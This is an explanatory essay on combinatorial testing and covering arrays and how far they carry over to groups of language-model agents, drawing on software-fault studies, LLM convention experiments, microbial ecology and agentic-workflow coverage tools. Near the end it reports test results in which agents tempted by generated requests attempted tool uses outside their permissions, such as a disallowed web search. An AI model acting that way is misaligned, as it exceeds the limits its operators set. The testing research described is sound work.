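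They compared these figures with earlier studies of other kinds of software. One covered 15 years of US medical device recalls. Of the 109 recalls with enough detail to analyse, 97% involved flaws that pairwise tests could have detected, and only three needed more than two conditions. The most complex needed four, and involved a drug pump that failed when a patient had received a dose on demand, 31 days had elapsed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged. Another study examined bug reports for early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. One or two conditions triggered more than 70% of those failures, and none needed more than six.

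The interaction rule is the finding that nearly all recorded software failures need only a few factors to trigger them, at most about six. It applies to serious failures as well as trivial ones. Kuhn and colleagues mention the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, triggered simply by a higher horizontal velocity than its predecessor's, and the disabling of the warship USS Yorktown by a zero in one database field. In their data, failures in development projects took more conditions to trigger than failures in fielded products. They had expected the opposite, since testing should have removed the simple failures from software already in use.

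Of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices in the medical study, 233 had too little information to analyse. If complex failures are harder to diagnose and write up, they will be over-represented among those missing cases. The browser and server data probably overstate the number of conditions needed, because the researchers counted a condition when a bug report did not make clear whether it was necessary. Some failures that seem to need five or six conditions may therefore need fewer. All the studies describe only failures that someone noticed. A failure that needed ten particular conditions might not yet have occurred, or might have occurred once without anyone being able to reproduce it.

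The case closest to an AI agent gave the weakest result. NASA's Deep Space 1 probe carried an experimental planner, the Remote Agent, that decided on spacecraft operations without human intervention. Pairwise tests detected over 80% of the bugs that affected the correctness of its plans or its ability to find a feasible one, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. The study did not investigate how many conditions had to combine to trigger the remaining bugs. Tests of strength three might have caught them, or the bugs might have depended on something that such tests do not vary at any strength.

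Kuhn and colleagues concluded from these data that if every fault in a system takes t or fewer factors to trigger, an array of strength t is as good as testing everything. They added that a tester can never know the right t in advance, and suggested basing it on a long record of failures in similar systems, plus a margin. If no failure in those systems involved more than four factors, for example, the tester would use strength five. Groups of language-model agents have little history of this kind, and it is an open question whether the rule applies to them.

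They also require that the factors have few distinct values and that the software's behaviour not depend on complex sequences of events. The first condition often fails because quantities such as prices vary continuously. Testers then divide the range into classes and assume that the software treats all the values in a class alike. Kuhn and colleagues call this "pseudoexhaustive" testing, because a badly drawn class can hide a failure at any strength. NIST describes testing at strengths four to six as "effectively exhaustive" on its current page, *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, but says that there is no guarantee of finding all defects.

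Language-model agents add a further difficulty because they may respond differently to the same scenario on different runs. An array ensures that each combination occurs, but if a combination causes a failure only one time in ten, a single test of it will probably pass. If only one row can trigger the failure, the tester would have to run the whole array about 22 times to have a 90% chance of seeing it.

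### How much better is an array than random tests?

Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues report a trial in ten commercial software projects. In each, one small team chose its tests in the usual way and another used a pairwise tool on the same application. The pairwise teams found 2.4 times as many defects per hour on average and 13% more defects in total, and they missed none that the other teams found. Justin Hunter, who ran the trial and co-wrote the article, had since founded a company that sells such tools. Even if these results are accurate, the trial compared pairwise tests only with tests people chose in their usual way. It therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from covering every pair and how much from having more varied tests, which random testing also provides without a generator.

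If each value is equally likely, the chance that a random test contains a given combination of t values is 1/vᵗ, and the chance that at least one of m random tests contains it is 1 − (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᵐ. For the ten banks, 24 random tests have a 79% chance of including a given pair of states. On average they leave out about 153 of the 720 pairs, whereas the array of 24 tests leaves out none. With 144 random tests, the chance of including a given triple is 90%.

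The number of factors, k, does not appear in that formula. Ten thousand random tests are as likely to contain a given combination in a system with a thousand factors as in one with ten. Covering arrays do grow with k, so the larger the system, the smaller the advantage of an array over the same number of random tests. The sizes in NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)*, which lists arrays of strength four for factors with six values, make this easy to see:

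| Factors | Tests in NIST's array | Chance that as many random tests contain a given four-way combination |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,628 | 71.5% |
| 10 | 3,713 | 94.3% |
| 20 | 6,015 | 99.0% |
| 38 | 8,357 | 99.8% |

IPOG-F generated these arrays, which are not always the smallest possible, so the comparison slightly favors random testing. With 38 factors, the random tests would still miss about 150,000 of the 96 million combinations. But if the system has only one fault of this kind, the random tests are almost as likely as the array to find it.

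Arcuri and Briand (2012) analysed these probabilities in *Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing*. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017) summarise the result in *Test them all, is it worth it?*, writing that random sampling may outperform other strategies when there are no constraints between the options. This condition matters because the formula assumes that every combination of values is possible and that all values are equally likely. Constraints can make some permitted combinations very rare, and random tests will then mostly miss them.

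The formula also concerns one particular combination, but many combinations may cause the same failure. Any six of the ten agents can bring payments down by withholding, so this failure is much easier to find than its interaction order suggests. About 2% of joint states have six or more agents withholding, so 24 random tests have a 38% chance of including one, and 144 tests have a 94% chance. If the failure instead required six particular banks to each be in a specified state, 24 random tests would have only a 0.6% chance of including it. A tester who knows only that a failure has interaction order six therefore cannot say how many random tests are needed to find it.

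### JHipster: a system tested in full

Most comparisons of test methods use lists of known bugs and so cannot count the bugs that every method missed. Halin and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every configuration of JHipster, a popular open-source tool that generates web application code from a user's choices of database, login method and so on. JHipster has 48 options, with 15 constraints on how they combine. The researchers excluded some variants, such as those with a proprietary database, which left 26,256 configurations to test.

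Two people spent four months building the setup to generate, compile and test every configuration of JHipster. The run occupied 80 machines for four nights and used 4,376 hours of computing time. In total, 9,376 configurations (35.7%) failed. Six faults explained about 97% of the failures, and the researchers traced the remaining 242 to their own test environment. Five of the faults required a combination of two options, and the sixth required four. JHipster thus fit the interaction rule, and because the run covered every configuration, the record includes every failure that the tests could detect.

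With the truth known, Halin and colleagues could score other ways of choosing configurations. They drew the random samples 100 times and averaged the results:

| Configurations tested | Faults found by an array (of 6) | Faults found by random tests, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (strength 1) | 2 | 2.18 |
| 41 (strength 2) | 5 | 4.49 |
| 126 (strength 3) | 6 | 5.28 |
| 374 (strength 4) | 6 | 5.58 |

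The pairwise sample was certain to find the five two-option faults, so the one it missed was the four-option fault. The strength-three array found that fault by luck. An array that covers all triples also contains many combinations of four options, and the one that triggers this fault was among them.

Halin and colleagues call random testing a strong baseline and the arrays only slightly more efficient. Random testing comes close because most of the faults affected many configurations. One of them, the MariaDB database combined with the build tool Gradle, caused 3,519 failures, and any sample of reasonable size would include some of those. The arrays have a clearer advantage with the rarest fault, which occurred when the MongoDB database was combined with the option to log in through a social network. Only 128 configurations, or 0.5%, had this combination. A random sample of 41 has about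 an 18% chance of including at least one of them, while a pairwise array always does.

The 12 configurations that the developers routinely tested did worst, revealing none of the six faults. Twelve random configurations found 2.7 on average. The developers had built their set around the options that users chose most often. They argued that a fault in a popular option does much more harm than one in a rare combination, and that random sampling could miss a fault affecting many users. They also said that their free testing service limited how many configurations they could try. Their 12 configurations did confirm that the popular combinations worked, which neither a random sample nor an array is designed to do.

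Two features of the study limit how far it applies to AI agents. JHipster's failures were easy to identify, because the generated application either built and passed its tests or did not. A tester of a simulated market first has to decide what counts as a failure. The study was also exhaustive only in the configurations it covered. The automatic tests ran on average about 45% of each application's Java code, and they did not explore what users might do with the application over time. Sequences in which one action leads to another make up far more of the behaviour of interacting agents.

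### Covering the order of events

An ordinary covering array specifies which values occur together, but not the order of events. Kuhn and colleagues warned that the method may therefore be less effective for software whose testing depends on sequences of events. They cited a failure on the Mars Pathfinder probe, in which a complex series of events left critical processes deadlocked.

Sequence covering arrays apply the same idea to order. Each row is one ordering of a list of events, and for any t of the events, every possible relative order appears in at least one row, possibly with other events in between. For t = 2, any ordering and its reverse are always enough. If ten banks each make one payment, there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, but two tests, one running the payments from bank 1 to bank 10 and the other from bank 10 to bank 1, cover both orders of every pair.

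For t = 3 there must be at least 3! = 6 tests, because any three events have six possible orders. With four banks, six tests are enough:

| Test | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Bank 3 | Bank 4 |
| 2 | Bank 2 | Bank 1 | Bank 4 | Bank 3 |
| 3 | Bank 4 | Bank 1 | Bank 3 | Bank 2 |
| 4 | Bank 3 | Bank 1 | Bank 4 | Bank 2 |
| 5 | Bank 4 | Bank 2 | Bank 3 | Bank 1 |
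| 6 | Bank 3 | Bank 2 | Bank 4 | Bank 1 |

Ignoring bank 4 leaves the orders 1-2-3, 2-1-3, 1-3-2, 3-1-2, 2-3-1 and 3-2-1, which are all the possible orders of the other three banks. Ignoring any other bank also leaves every order of the remaining three. The array needs only six of the 24 possible orders of the four banks. As with ordinary arrays, the saving increases with the number of events.

Some failures depend on both order and state. For example, a brief failure occurs when a sixth agent starts to withhold before one of the other five stops. Two tests can cover both orders of those events, but they reveal the failure only if five agents are already withholding at the start. The tester could run every starting state in an ordinary array with every ordering in a sequence array, which would take 24 × 2 = 48 tests for the two smallest arrays. These tests would include both orders of any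 two events, but not necessarily from the one starting state in which the order matters.

The method also assumes that the tester controls the order of events and that each event happens once. This is reasonable for outside events, such as a rumour, a power cut or a large payment request. But agents decide when to act, and may act repeatedly in response to one another. In a simulation, the tester can hold back one agent's action until another has finished, but cannot list in advance the actions that the agents will choose.

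### A proposal for groups of autonomous agents

Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, proposed using covering arrays as part of a plan for testing groups of autonomous agents. In their example, a network of satellites searches a wide area of ocean for suspicious vessels. When one satellite detects a suspicious vessel, the network has to track it while continuing the search. The paper presents the framework but reports no experiment.

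The framework calls for thorough tests of small parts and fewer tests of large assemblies, because tests become slower and more expensive as parts are combined. Testers might run a satellite's software on thousands of simulated inputs, but they can run only a few trials of a network in orbit. Covering arrays are mainly useful between these stages, when testers join parts that work separately and look for combinations that fail. In tests of the whole network, each satellite is a factor, as are conditions such as storms, damage, lost connections and an adversary's attacks. Each added satellite therefore adds a factor, but the number of tests grows only logarithmically with the number of factors.

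In the worked example, however, Lanus and colleagues use a covering array only for the AI program that assigns tasks to the satellites. The array's factors include the vessels' country of origin, type, size and location, and the tester adds tests wherever the program's performance is uncertain or changes sharply. For the complete network, they switch to a statistical experiment in which different teams of ground controllers handle the same scenarios. They are cautious at this level partly because nobody may be able to define correct behaviour for a system that has kept learning in changing conditions. The tester still has to judge the outcome of any scenario an array supplies. Because the satellites' software keeps learning, the framework also includes tests after deployment.

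Lanus and colleagues also identify a problem specific to groups of similar agents. Suppose that two identical satellites can occupy two positions. An ordinary generator treats the satellites as different factors and produces tests with each satellite in each position, although swapping them changes nothing. Listing all the duplicates as forbidden combinations could take too much computation for a large network. They suggest, as a hypothesis for future work, borrowing an idea from sequence covering arrays and imposing an order on the interchangeable factors so that the generator never produces the duplicates.

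For the ten banks, a covering array can waste many tests. If the agents are interchangeable, the million joint states reduce to 286 cases, and a tester can run them all with about half the 576 tests in the strength-four array. A covering array is more useful when the banks differ in ways that might matter. Symmetry then doesn't reduce the number of cases, and the tester must choose between running all 1,048,576 joint states and running 13,456 tests that are certain to include any failure with an interaction order of six or less.

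## Do failures among many AI systems depend on only a few factors?

A covering array is short only if the failures it targets depend on combinations of a few factors. The 2004 fault data of Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo support the assumption that failures in ordinary software do. But a group of agents can also fail because too many members do the same thing at once, and the number of factors needed to trigger such a failure can rise with the size of the group.

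### Threshold failures

A threshold failure occurs when the number of agents in some state reaches a certain level. In the ten-agent example that level is six, so the interaction order is also six. If there were 100 banks and payments failed when 60 of their agents withheld, the interaction order would be 60, and an array certain to catch the failure would need at least 4⁶⁰ tests, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶.

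Yet one scenario in which all 100 agents withhold is enough to bring payments down, and it includes all of the about 1.4 × 10²⁸ possible groups of 60 agents. A tester who doesn't know which state is dangerous can run four scenarios (all paying, all delaying, all withholding, all offline), which would expose any failure that occurs whenever enough agents share a state.

A high interaction order therefore doesn't make a failure hard to find. The array is so long because it also has to catch failures that occur only when 60 particular banks are each in a specified state. The threshold failure is easy to find because it has a simple structure. It doesn't matter which agents withhold, and payments stay down if more of them withhold (a property called monotonicity).

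A tester who can rely on both properties can also find the threshold quickly. They start with 50 agents withholding, then try 75 if payments go through or 25 if payments fail, and keep halving the remaining range. Seven tests are enough to locate any threshold among 100 agents if the same scenario always has the same outcome.

Safeguards can destroy monotonicity. Suppose the operator of the ten banks' payment system adds an emergency rule that releases all payments when eight or more agents withhold. Payments now fail only when six or seven withhold. The all-withholding scenario triggers the emergency rule and passes, so a tester who ran only that scenario would wrongly conclude that the system was safe. The interaction order also rises to nine, because six agents must withhold and three must not. A covering array guaranteed to catch the failure would need at least 4⁹ = 262,144 tests. If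 the agents are interchangeable, eleven scenarios, with zero to ten agents withholding, would still find it.

### When agents move together

Random testing finds threshold failures much less often as the group grows. If the tester draws each agent's state independently, with all four states equally likely, about 2% of scenarios for the ten banks cause a failure. For 100 agents and a threshold of 60, the probability is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³. On average 25 agents withhold, with a standard deviation of 4.3, so 60 is about eight standard deviations above the mean. At one scenario per second, the tester would wait about 240,000 years on average to see a failure.

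That figure applies only to the tester's random scenarios. In the real payment system, agents receive the same news and may run on the same model. Suppose that on one day in a hundred a rumour makes each agent 90% likely to withhold, and on all other days the agents behave independently as before. With 100 agents, payments now fail on about 1% of days, because a rumour almost always pushes the number withholding past 60. That makes failure about 75 billion times more likely than it was without the rumour. For the ten banks, the same shock raises the probability only from about 2% to about 3%. A large group is much less likely to fail than a small one when its members act independently, but correlation removes nearly all of that advantage.

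The change is hard to detect in one agent or in a pair. Each agent now withholds 25.7% of the time instead of 25%. The correlation between any two agents' decisions to withhold is about 0.02, where zero means no linear relationship and one means they always match. Someone comparing two of the banks over 1,000 days could not reliably distinguish this from zero, because chance often produces correlations of 0.03 in either direction in a record of that length.

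Uniform sampling gives every joint state the same weight, so it undersamples the aligned states that shared models and shared news make likely. A low-strength covering array can do the same, because its rows usually mix the four states.

The interaction order also depends on what the tester lists as a factor. If the factors are the agents' own states, the failure among 100 banks has order 60. If the tester includes the rumour as a factor and lets the agents respond to it, the failure has order one, because the rumour alone is nearly always enough. Two scenarios, one with the rumour and one without, would then reveal the failure. A few causes can move many agents, which is probably the best reason to expect the interaction rule to extend to groups of agents. But the tester has to have thought of the cause, and a rumour about a bank is much easier to think of than an unusual phrase in a market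 bulletin that one language model misreads.

### From one agent to a population

Testers could skip most group scenarios if tests of single agents or pairs predicted how agents respond to one another. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, examined how well the behavior of single agents predicts that of a population. In their game, the software picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees a record of its last five rounds, but its prompt doesn't mention that it belongs to a population, and it gets no reward for group-wide agreement.

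Populations of 24 agents settled on a single name out of ten with all four models tested (Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Populations of 200 also reached agreement. To see whether individual preferences explained which name won, the researchers reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. Agents with an empty memory showed no statistically significant preference in 5,000 to 10,000 trials per model, yet the populations tended to settle on M.

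Llama 3.1's choices show where this collective bias came from. Agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first round, 48.7% in their second and 56.3% in their third. After one mismatch, an agent almost always switched to the name its partner had used. After two mismatches in a row, however, agents favored M. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 84.8% of the time, while one that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q only 45.1% of the time. As more agents chose M, more of them succeeded with it, so they kept using it.

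The agents were therefore unbiased only on their first move. The asymmetry was already present in how each agent responded to its history, and a tester could have found it without a group by giving a single agent the eight most likely two-round histories. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that group behaviour cannot be predicted from individuals, and better evidence against the common practice of testing an individual agent with a blank memory and a single question.

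Once a population had settled on one letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the other, and measured the smallest share that would convert the rest. This threshold was as low as 2% for Llama 3, or one agent in a population of 48, and as high as 67% for Llama 2. It also depended on which letter the population had settled on. Llama 3.1 populations that started on the weaker letter abandoned it without any added agents. If real payment agents vary as much, a tester who finds that six must withhold before payments fail would have to measure the threshold again after any change of model.

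### The effect of group size

A follow-up by the same three researchers and a fourth, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), examined more group sizes. It used the two-name game with eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive, such as "man" and "woman". All agents in a population ran on the same model, which was GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or Qwen QwQ-32B.

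Interaction sometimes strengthened an agent's initial preference, sometimes created one where there had been none, and sometimes reversed it. Llama agents, for example, initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". A tester who had tried only groups of two to five would have seen no reversal. Individual agents on all four models had nearly identical tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on "his".

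Larger groups were nonetheless more predictable. In a small population, a word that gets an early lead by chance can quickly win, but in a large one, early chance events mostly cancel out and the result depends on the agents' shared way of responding to their histories. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" was 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% at four increasing population sizes. For each model and word pair, above a certain population size, all the runs that reached agreement ended on the same word. That size was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

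Running 10,000 language-model agents directly would have been too expensive, so the researchers recorded how likely a single agent was to choose each word after every possible history. Each past round has four possible outcomes, because the agent and its partner each chose one of two words. With up to five rounds in memory, there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 histories. A table of 1,365 probabilities therefore completely describes an agent's behavior in this game, even though 24 such agents have about 10⁷⁵ joint states.

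For very large populations, Flint and colleagues didn't need to simulate individual agents at all. They used a mean-field theory, which tracks only the fraction of agents with each history:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the fraction of agents with history k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with history i will have history k after meeting an agent with history j. The first term on the right counts agents that leave history k, and the double sum counts those that enter it. The population can settle where the two balance, but some of these balance points are unstable, so a small disturbance sends the population elsewhere. When agreement on either word is stable, the starting mix determines which one wins. The theory also accounted for the exceptions, two word pairs on which large Llama populations never agreed.

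This result gives considerable support to the case for a short list of factors, because the outcome for thousands of agents followed from measurements of one agent and a rule for how two of them meet. However, the game is unusually easy to predict. All the agents are identical, they meet only in random pairs, and they can send just two words. With ten words and the same memory, the table would need about ten billion entries, and nobody could fill in a table for agents that exchange free text. The evidence for large populations is also less direct. Simulations based on the table closely matched direct runs of the models, but at the largest sizes the researchers were comparing two calculations from the same table.

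The sceptic can point to the reversal at six agents, which shows that extrapolating from tests of a few small groups can give the wrong answer even in this simple game. None of the models tested is current, so the particular words and thresholds matter less than how much they varied.

### Measuring what only the group reveals

Another way to study the problem is to measure how much information about a group is available only from several members together. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) divides the information that agents carry about an outcome into three types. Unique information comes from only one agent, redundant information is available from any of several, and synergistic information comes only from a combination. Suppose two agents each choose one of two payment channels at random, and their payments clash if they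 choose the same one. All the information about whether the payments will clash is synergistic, because an observer who sees only one choice learns nothing about the outcome and needs both to determine it.

Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcome that matters. This makes claims of emergence testable, but the measurement also suffers from combinatorial explosion. The full decomposition of that information has four terms for two agents, 18 for three, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. They describe it as intractable for six or more variables, which would include the six-agent failure in the ten-agent example. Researchers therefore usually study pairs or triplets, or calculate a summary figure.

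They also point out that cloned or perfectly synchronised parts can provide only redundant information. When a rumour moves 100 banks together, an observer could infer most of what the agents were doing by looking at a few of them. By this criterion the alignment would count mainly as redundancy, although payments would still fail in a way that no agent could cause alone. This should reassure a tester, because one agent's response to the rumour would be a good guide to how its copies would respond.

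*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) had already applied these ideas to groups of ten agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten reacted in the same way, the total would swing back and forth past the target, so they needed to react differently from one another. Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three versions: one with plain instructions, one with a persona for each agent, and one with personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

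One of his tests measures how well the group's error in one round predicts its error in the next, and subtracts what each agent's own guess predicts. A positive score indicates synergy, meaning that the group's error contains information that the separate guesses don't. Only about 3.5% of individual groups had a significant score at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce, so the evidence for synergy comes from pooling the groups. The pooled result was highly significant in every version. A separate test of corrected scores was also significant in every version, although less strongly when agents had to think about the others (p = 0.02).

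Another of Riedl's tests, which bears more directly on interaction order, compares how well three agents together predict the group's next error with how well the best two of them do. The third agent added almost nothing in both versions with personas. It added a little with plain instructions, which Riedl attributes to temporary fluctuations. He suggests that pairs were enough because the agents all responded to the same group-wide feedback and could not observe one another.

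Of the language-model experiments, this one comes closest to supporting the interaction rule, but the support is limited. Ten agents form 120 triplets, and Riedl used the median result for each group, so a few triplets with strong synergy could have gone unnoticed. He acknowledges that his pairwise measures necessarily miss higher-order synergy. He also studied only one task, though he repeated it with four other models. Three gave broadly similar results, and the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, largely failed to coordinate. Finally, the tests measure how well agents' guesses predict the group's error, not how many agents must act in particular ways for the group to fail.

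### A favourable case from microbiology

Biologists have tested more directly whether the behavior of pairs predicts the behavior of groups, because they can grow the same few species in many combinations. Friedman, Higgins and Gore (2017), in *Community structure follows simple assembly rules in microbial microcosms*, worked with eight species of soil bacteria. They mixed species together, let them grow for 48 hours and diluted the culture 1,500-fold into fresh medium. They repeated this for five cycles (supplementary material), then recorded which species had survived.

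Their rule predicts which species will survive in a mixture using only the results of competitions between pairs. It predicts that the survivors will be species that can all coexist with one another in pairs, and that any species a survivor drives out in a pair will disappear. For mixtures of three species, the rule predicted survival with about 90% accuracy. For seven or eight species, the researchers also needed the results of the three-species competitions to reach a similar accuracy. Eight species can form 247 mixtures of two or more, but these predictions require testing only the 28 pairs and 56 triplets. Nearly every mixture also ended in the same stable community regardless of its starting proportions, so testing one starting condition could replace testing many.

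Later work mostly supports the rule, with some exceptions. *Mortality causes universal changes in microbial community composition* describes its success with communities of three and four species. In *Transitive interactions among rhizobia determine their symbiotic fitness*, pairwise contests predicted the make-up of communities of six and eight strains of rhizobia, bacteria that live in partnership with legumes. The strains formed a consistent ranking, so if one beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third. This ranking explains why pairwise contests were enough, since adding strains doesn't change which of two is stronger.

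Pairwise results predict other communities less well. In *Evolution of One Species Increases Resistance to Invasion*, they were inconsistent with 8 of 36 three-species cultures (22%), and yeast unexpectedly survived in all eight. How well a species grew alone did not reliably predict the results of either two-species or three-species cultures. A review, *Multi-Replicated Enrichment Communities as a Model System in Microbial Ecology*, reports that the original rule becomes less predictive as communities grow.

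For AI systems, the useful part of this work is the method. A tester can run agents in pairs, predict what triplets will do, and then run some triplets to check the predictions. If the predictions fail for three agents, the tester has little reason to trust them for ten. But correct predictions about triplets wouldn't rule out a threshold in a larger group, such as the one at six in the ten-agent example. Also, 90% accuracy is less impressive for safety testing than for ecology, because the rare wrong predictions may be the failures the tester is looking for.

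### Counting the conditions behind a failure

*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question of interaction order. It examined whether the effects of one or two disturbances on single AI models predict the effects of three or four. Four of the five models processed images, and the fifth compared questions written in English. The disturbances included blur and brightness changes for images, and typing errors and synonyms for text. Each had six levels, from absent to severe.

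If the disturbances acted independently, the researchers could predict their combined effect by multiplying. A model that stays correct on 90% of images after one disturbance, 80% after another and 70% after a third would be correct on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% when all three occurred together. Because disturbances often interact, the researchers instead used a statistical model. Three disturbances with six levels each, counting absence as a level, have 216 combinations. The researchers trained the statistical model on results from the 91 combinations with at most two disturbances present and used it to predict results for the other 125.

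The overall error in estimated accuracy was less than 7%, and the method reduced the number of model runs by 60–80%. The estimates were worse when all three disturbances were fairly strong, with an error of about 11 percentage points in the worst case. So results for one and two disturbances contained most of the information about average performance. This finding is weaker than the interaction rule, because an estimate of the average can be good even if a rare combination fails badly. The study also tested models working alone, with no other agents to react to.

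None of these experiments counted how many factors had to combine to cause each failure, which Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo did for NASA's error reports. A comparable study of interacting agents would collect group failures and reduce each one to the smallest set of conditions that still caused it. The researchers would have to run every reduced version many times to allow for variation between runs.

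Researchers would also have to change several factors at once. If seven of the ten banks' agents are withholding payments, payments stay down when any one of them starts paying again, because six are enough to keep them down. A researcher who changed one agent at a time would find that none of the seven was necessary, and might record a failure of order six as one that did not depend on the agents at all.

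## What do coverage metrics measure, and do they predict failures?

Nobody has yet compiled the records of group failures that testers would need to choose the strength of a covering array. Testers can still calculate how much of a parameter model their scenario set covers, whether or not the set is a covering array. A score of 90% means nearly complete coverage only of the items counted in the denominator. Researchers need experiments to determine whether scenario sets with higher scores also find more failures.

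### How the choice of list changes the score

Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, apply the counting behind covering arrays to data. Their example is a table of four animals from which an AI model might learn to tell species apart:

| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | No | Yes | Ocean |
| Wolf | Yes | Yes | Woods |
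| Otter | Yes | Yes | Ocean |
| Owl | No | No | Woods |

The t-way coverage of a scenario set is the share of all possible value combinations of t factors that appear in the set. The rows in this table are animals, but the calculation is the same. There are three pairs of features with four possible combinations each, for a total of 12. All four combinations of hair and habitat appear. Only three combinations of hair and live birth appear, because no animal in the table has hair without bearing live young. Only three combinations of live birth and habitat appear, because every ocean animal in the table bears live young. The table therefore contains 10 of the 12 combinations, and its two-way coverage is 0.83. Both missing combinations exist in nature, since the platypus has hair and lays eggs, and the cod lives in the ocean and lays eggs.

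Other lists give the same four animals quite different scores:

| What the tester counts | Items listed | Items present | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Pairs of values | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| Triples of values | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Pairs, after adding a column for whether the animal flies | 24 | 18 | 75% |
| Pairs, after deleting the live-birth column | 4 | 4 | 100% |

A tester can thus raise two-way coverage from 83% to 100% by recording less about the animals. The scores of two tests are comparable only if both used the same list.

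Even with the same list, two sets of scenarios can have equal coverage when only one of them exposes a failure. Suppose there are two sets of four scenarios for the ten banks, and in each set every agent starts once in each of its four states. In the first set the agents are staggered so that no more than three ever withhold together, while in the second all ten share a state in every scenario. Both sets contain 4 of the 16 combinations for every pair of agents, 4 of the 64 for every triple, and so on, so their t-way coverage is identical at every strength from one to ten. Yet payments fail only in the second set. The metric counts combinations without regard to which states they contain, but payments depend on which state the agents share.

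### Comparing the test with the place of use

Coverage is more informative when the denominator comes from the conditions a system will meet. Lanus and Freeman describe one such measure, set-difference coverage, which is the proportion of t-way combinations in dataset A that do not appear in dataset B. If A comes from the place where an AI model will work and B is its training data, a high value is a warning that the model will meet many combinations it was not trained on.

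Suppose a model has learned from the four animals and has to classify a cod, which has no hair, bears no live young and lives in the ocean. One of the cod's three pairs of values, no live birth with ocean, is absent from the training data, so the set difference is 1/3. Reversing the order of the two datasets changes the set difference to 0.8, because eight of the ten pairs in the training data are absent from the cod.

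In earlier work with Kuhn and Kacker, Lanus and Freeman tried the measure on images of planes in California. A model trained on images of Southern California performed worse on images of Northern California, but a model trained on the northern images did not perform worse on the southern ones. The measure would predict this difference, because the northern images covered 10% more of the two-way combinations in the southern images than the southern images covered of those in the northern ones. However, this is only one pair of regions, which may also have differed in ways that the recorded features missed.

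Lanus and Freeman cite two further results that agree with it. Retraining a model with a few images from the new region worked better when researchers chose the images by set difference than when they chose the same number at random. On a modified version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, models did better on test images whose feature combinations had all appeared in training.

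These experiments all used single image classifiers, but the operator of a payment system could make the same comparison for a group of agents by listing the combinations of states that occur in its logs and checking what share of them the scenario set leaves out.

### Turning a workflow into a list of items

Two testing tools from 2026 calculate coverage for workflows of language-model agents, in which a developer decides in advance what agents there are and how they work together. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) represents such a workflow as a graph. Its nodes are the agents and their tools, which are functions that an agent can call, such as one that changes a seat booking. Its edges record which tools each agent may use, which it must not use, and which agents can hand a task to which others. Each agent that a task can reach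 counts as one item to cover, and so does each edge that starts from such an agent.

One of their examples is an airline's customer service system. A triage agent passes each request either to an agent that answers common questions or to one that changes seats, and both can pass the conversation back. The list has 13 items: three agents, two permitted uses of a tool, four forbidden uses and four handovers.

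For each item, a language model writes a customer's request that should trigger it, without naming the agent or the tool. The test program runs the request and checks the record of what the agents did. If the item did not occur, the model gets the record and writes another request, up to five attempts. In one workflow, the item was a handover from an assistant to an agent that handled Spanish. The first three requests asked for help in Spanish, and the assistant answered them itself. The fourth also asked for a connection to someone who could assist in Spanish, and the assistant handed over the conversation.

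Kahani and Bagherzadeh applied the method to ten public workflows with 403 items in total. According to their results table, the tests triggered 45 of the 65 permitted tool uses (69%) and 31 of the 41 handovers (76%). The abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, but those denominators do not fit the total of 403, and the results for the ten workflows add up to the figures in the table.

The tests mostly missed items that were several handovers away from the starting agent or that belonged to agents with overlapping roles. But 11 of the 20 missed tool uses came from one investment workflow, where many of the listed tools were really handovers that the test program could not call as tools. Without that workflow, the score for permitted tools rises to 32 of 41, or 78%. A low score can therefore result from errors in the tool list as well as from weak tests.

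Coverage of forbidden tool uses is harder to interpret. The language model wrote requests meant to tempt an agent into using a tool outside its permissions, and in 23 of 248 cases (9%) the agent tried to. For example, one social-media agent, when asked for recent viral posts, attempted a web search that it was not allowed to make. An item counted as exercised only if an agent attempted the violation, so a low score is desirable here, unlike for permitted tools. But a score of zero could mean either that the agents always respect their limits or that the workflow is badly designed and nobody tested it skilfully. The other 225 cases show only that up to five requests each failed to produce a violation.

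These tests took about 11 hours and 3,637 calls to the language model that wrote the requests. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each evaluation once and used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write the requests and run the agents. They present the results as evidence that the method is feasible and don't claim that the rates would hold elsewhere.

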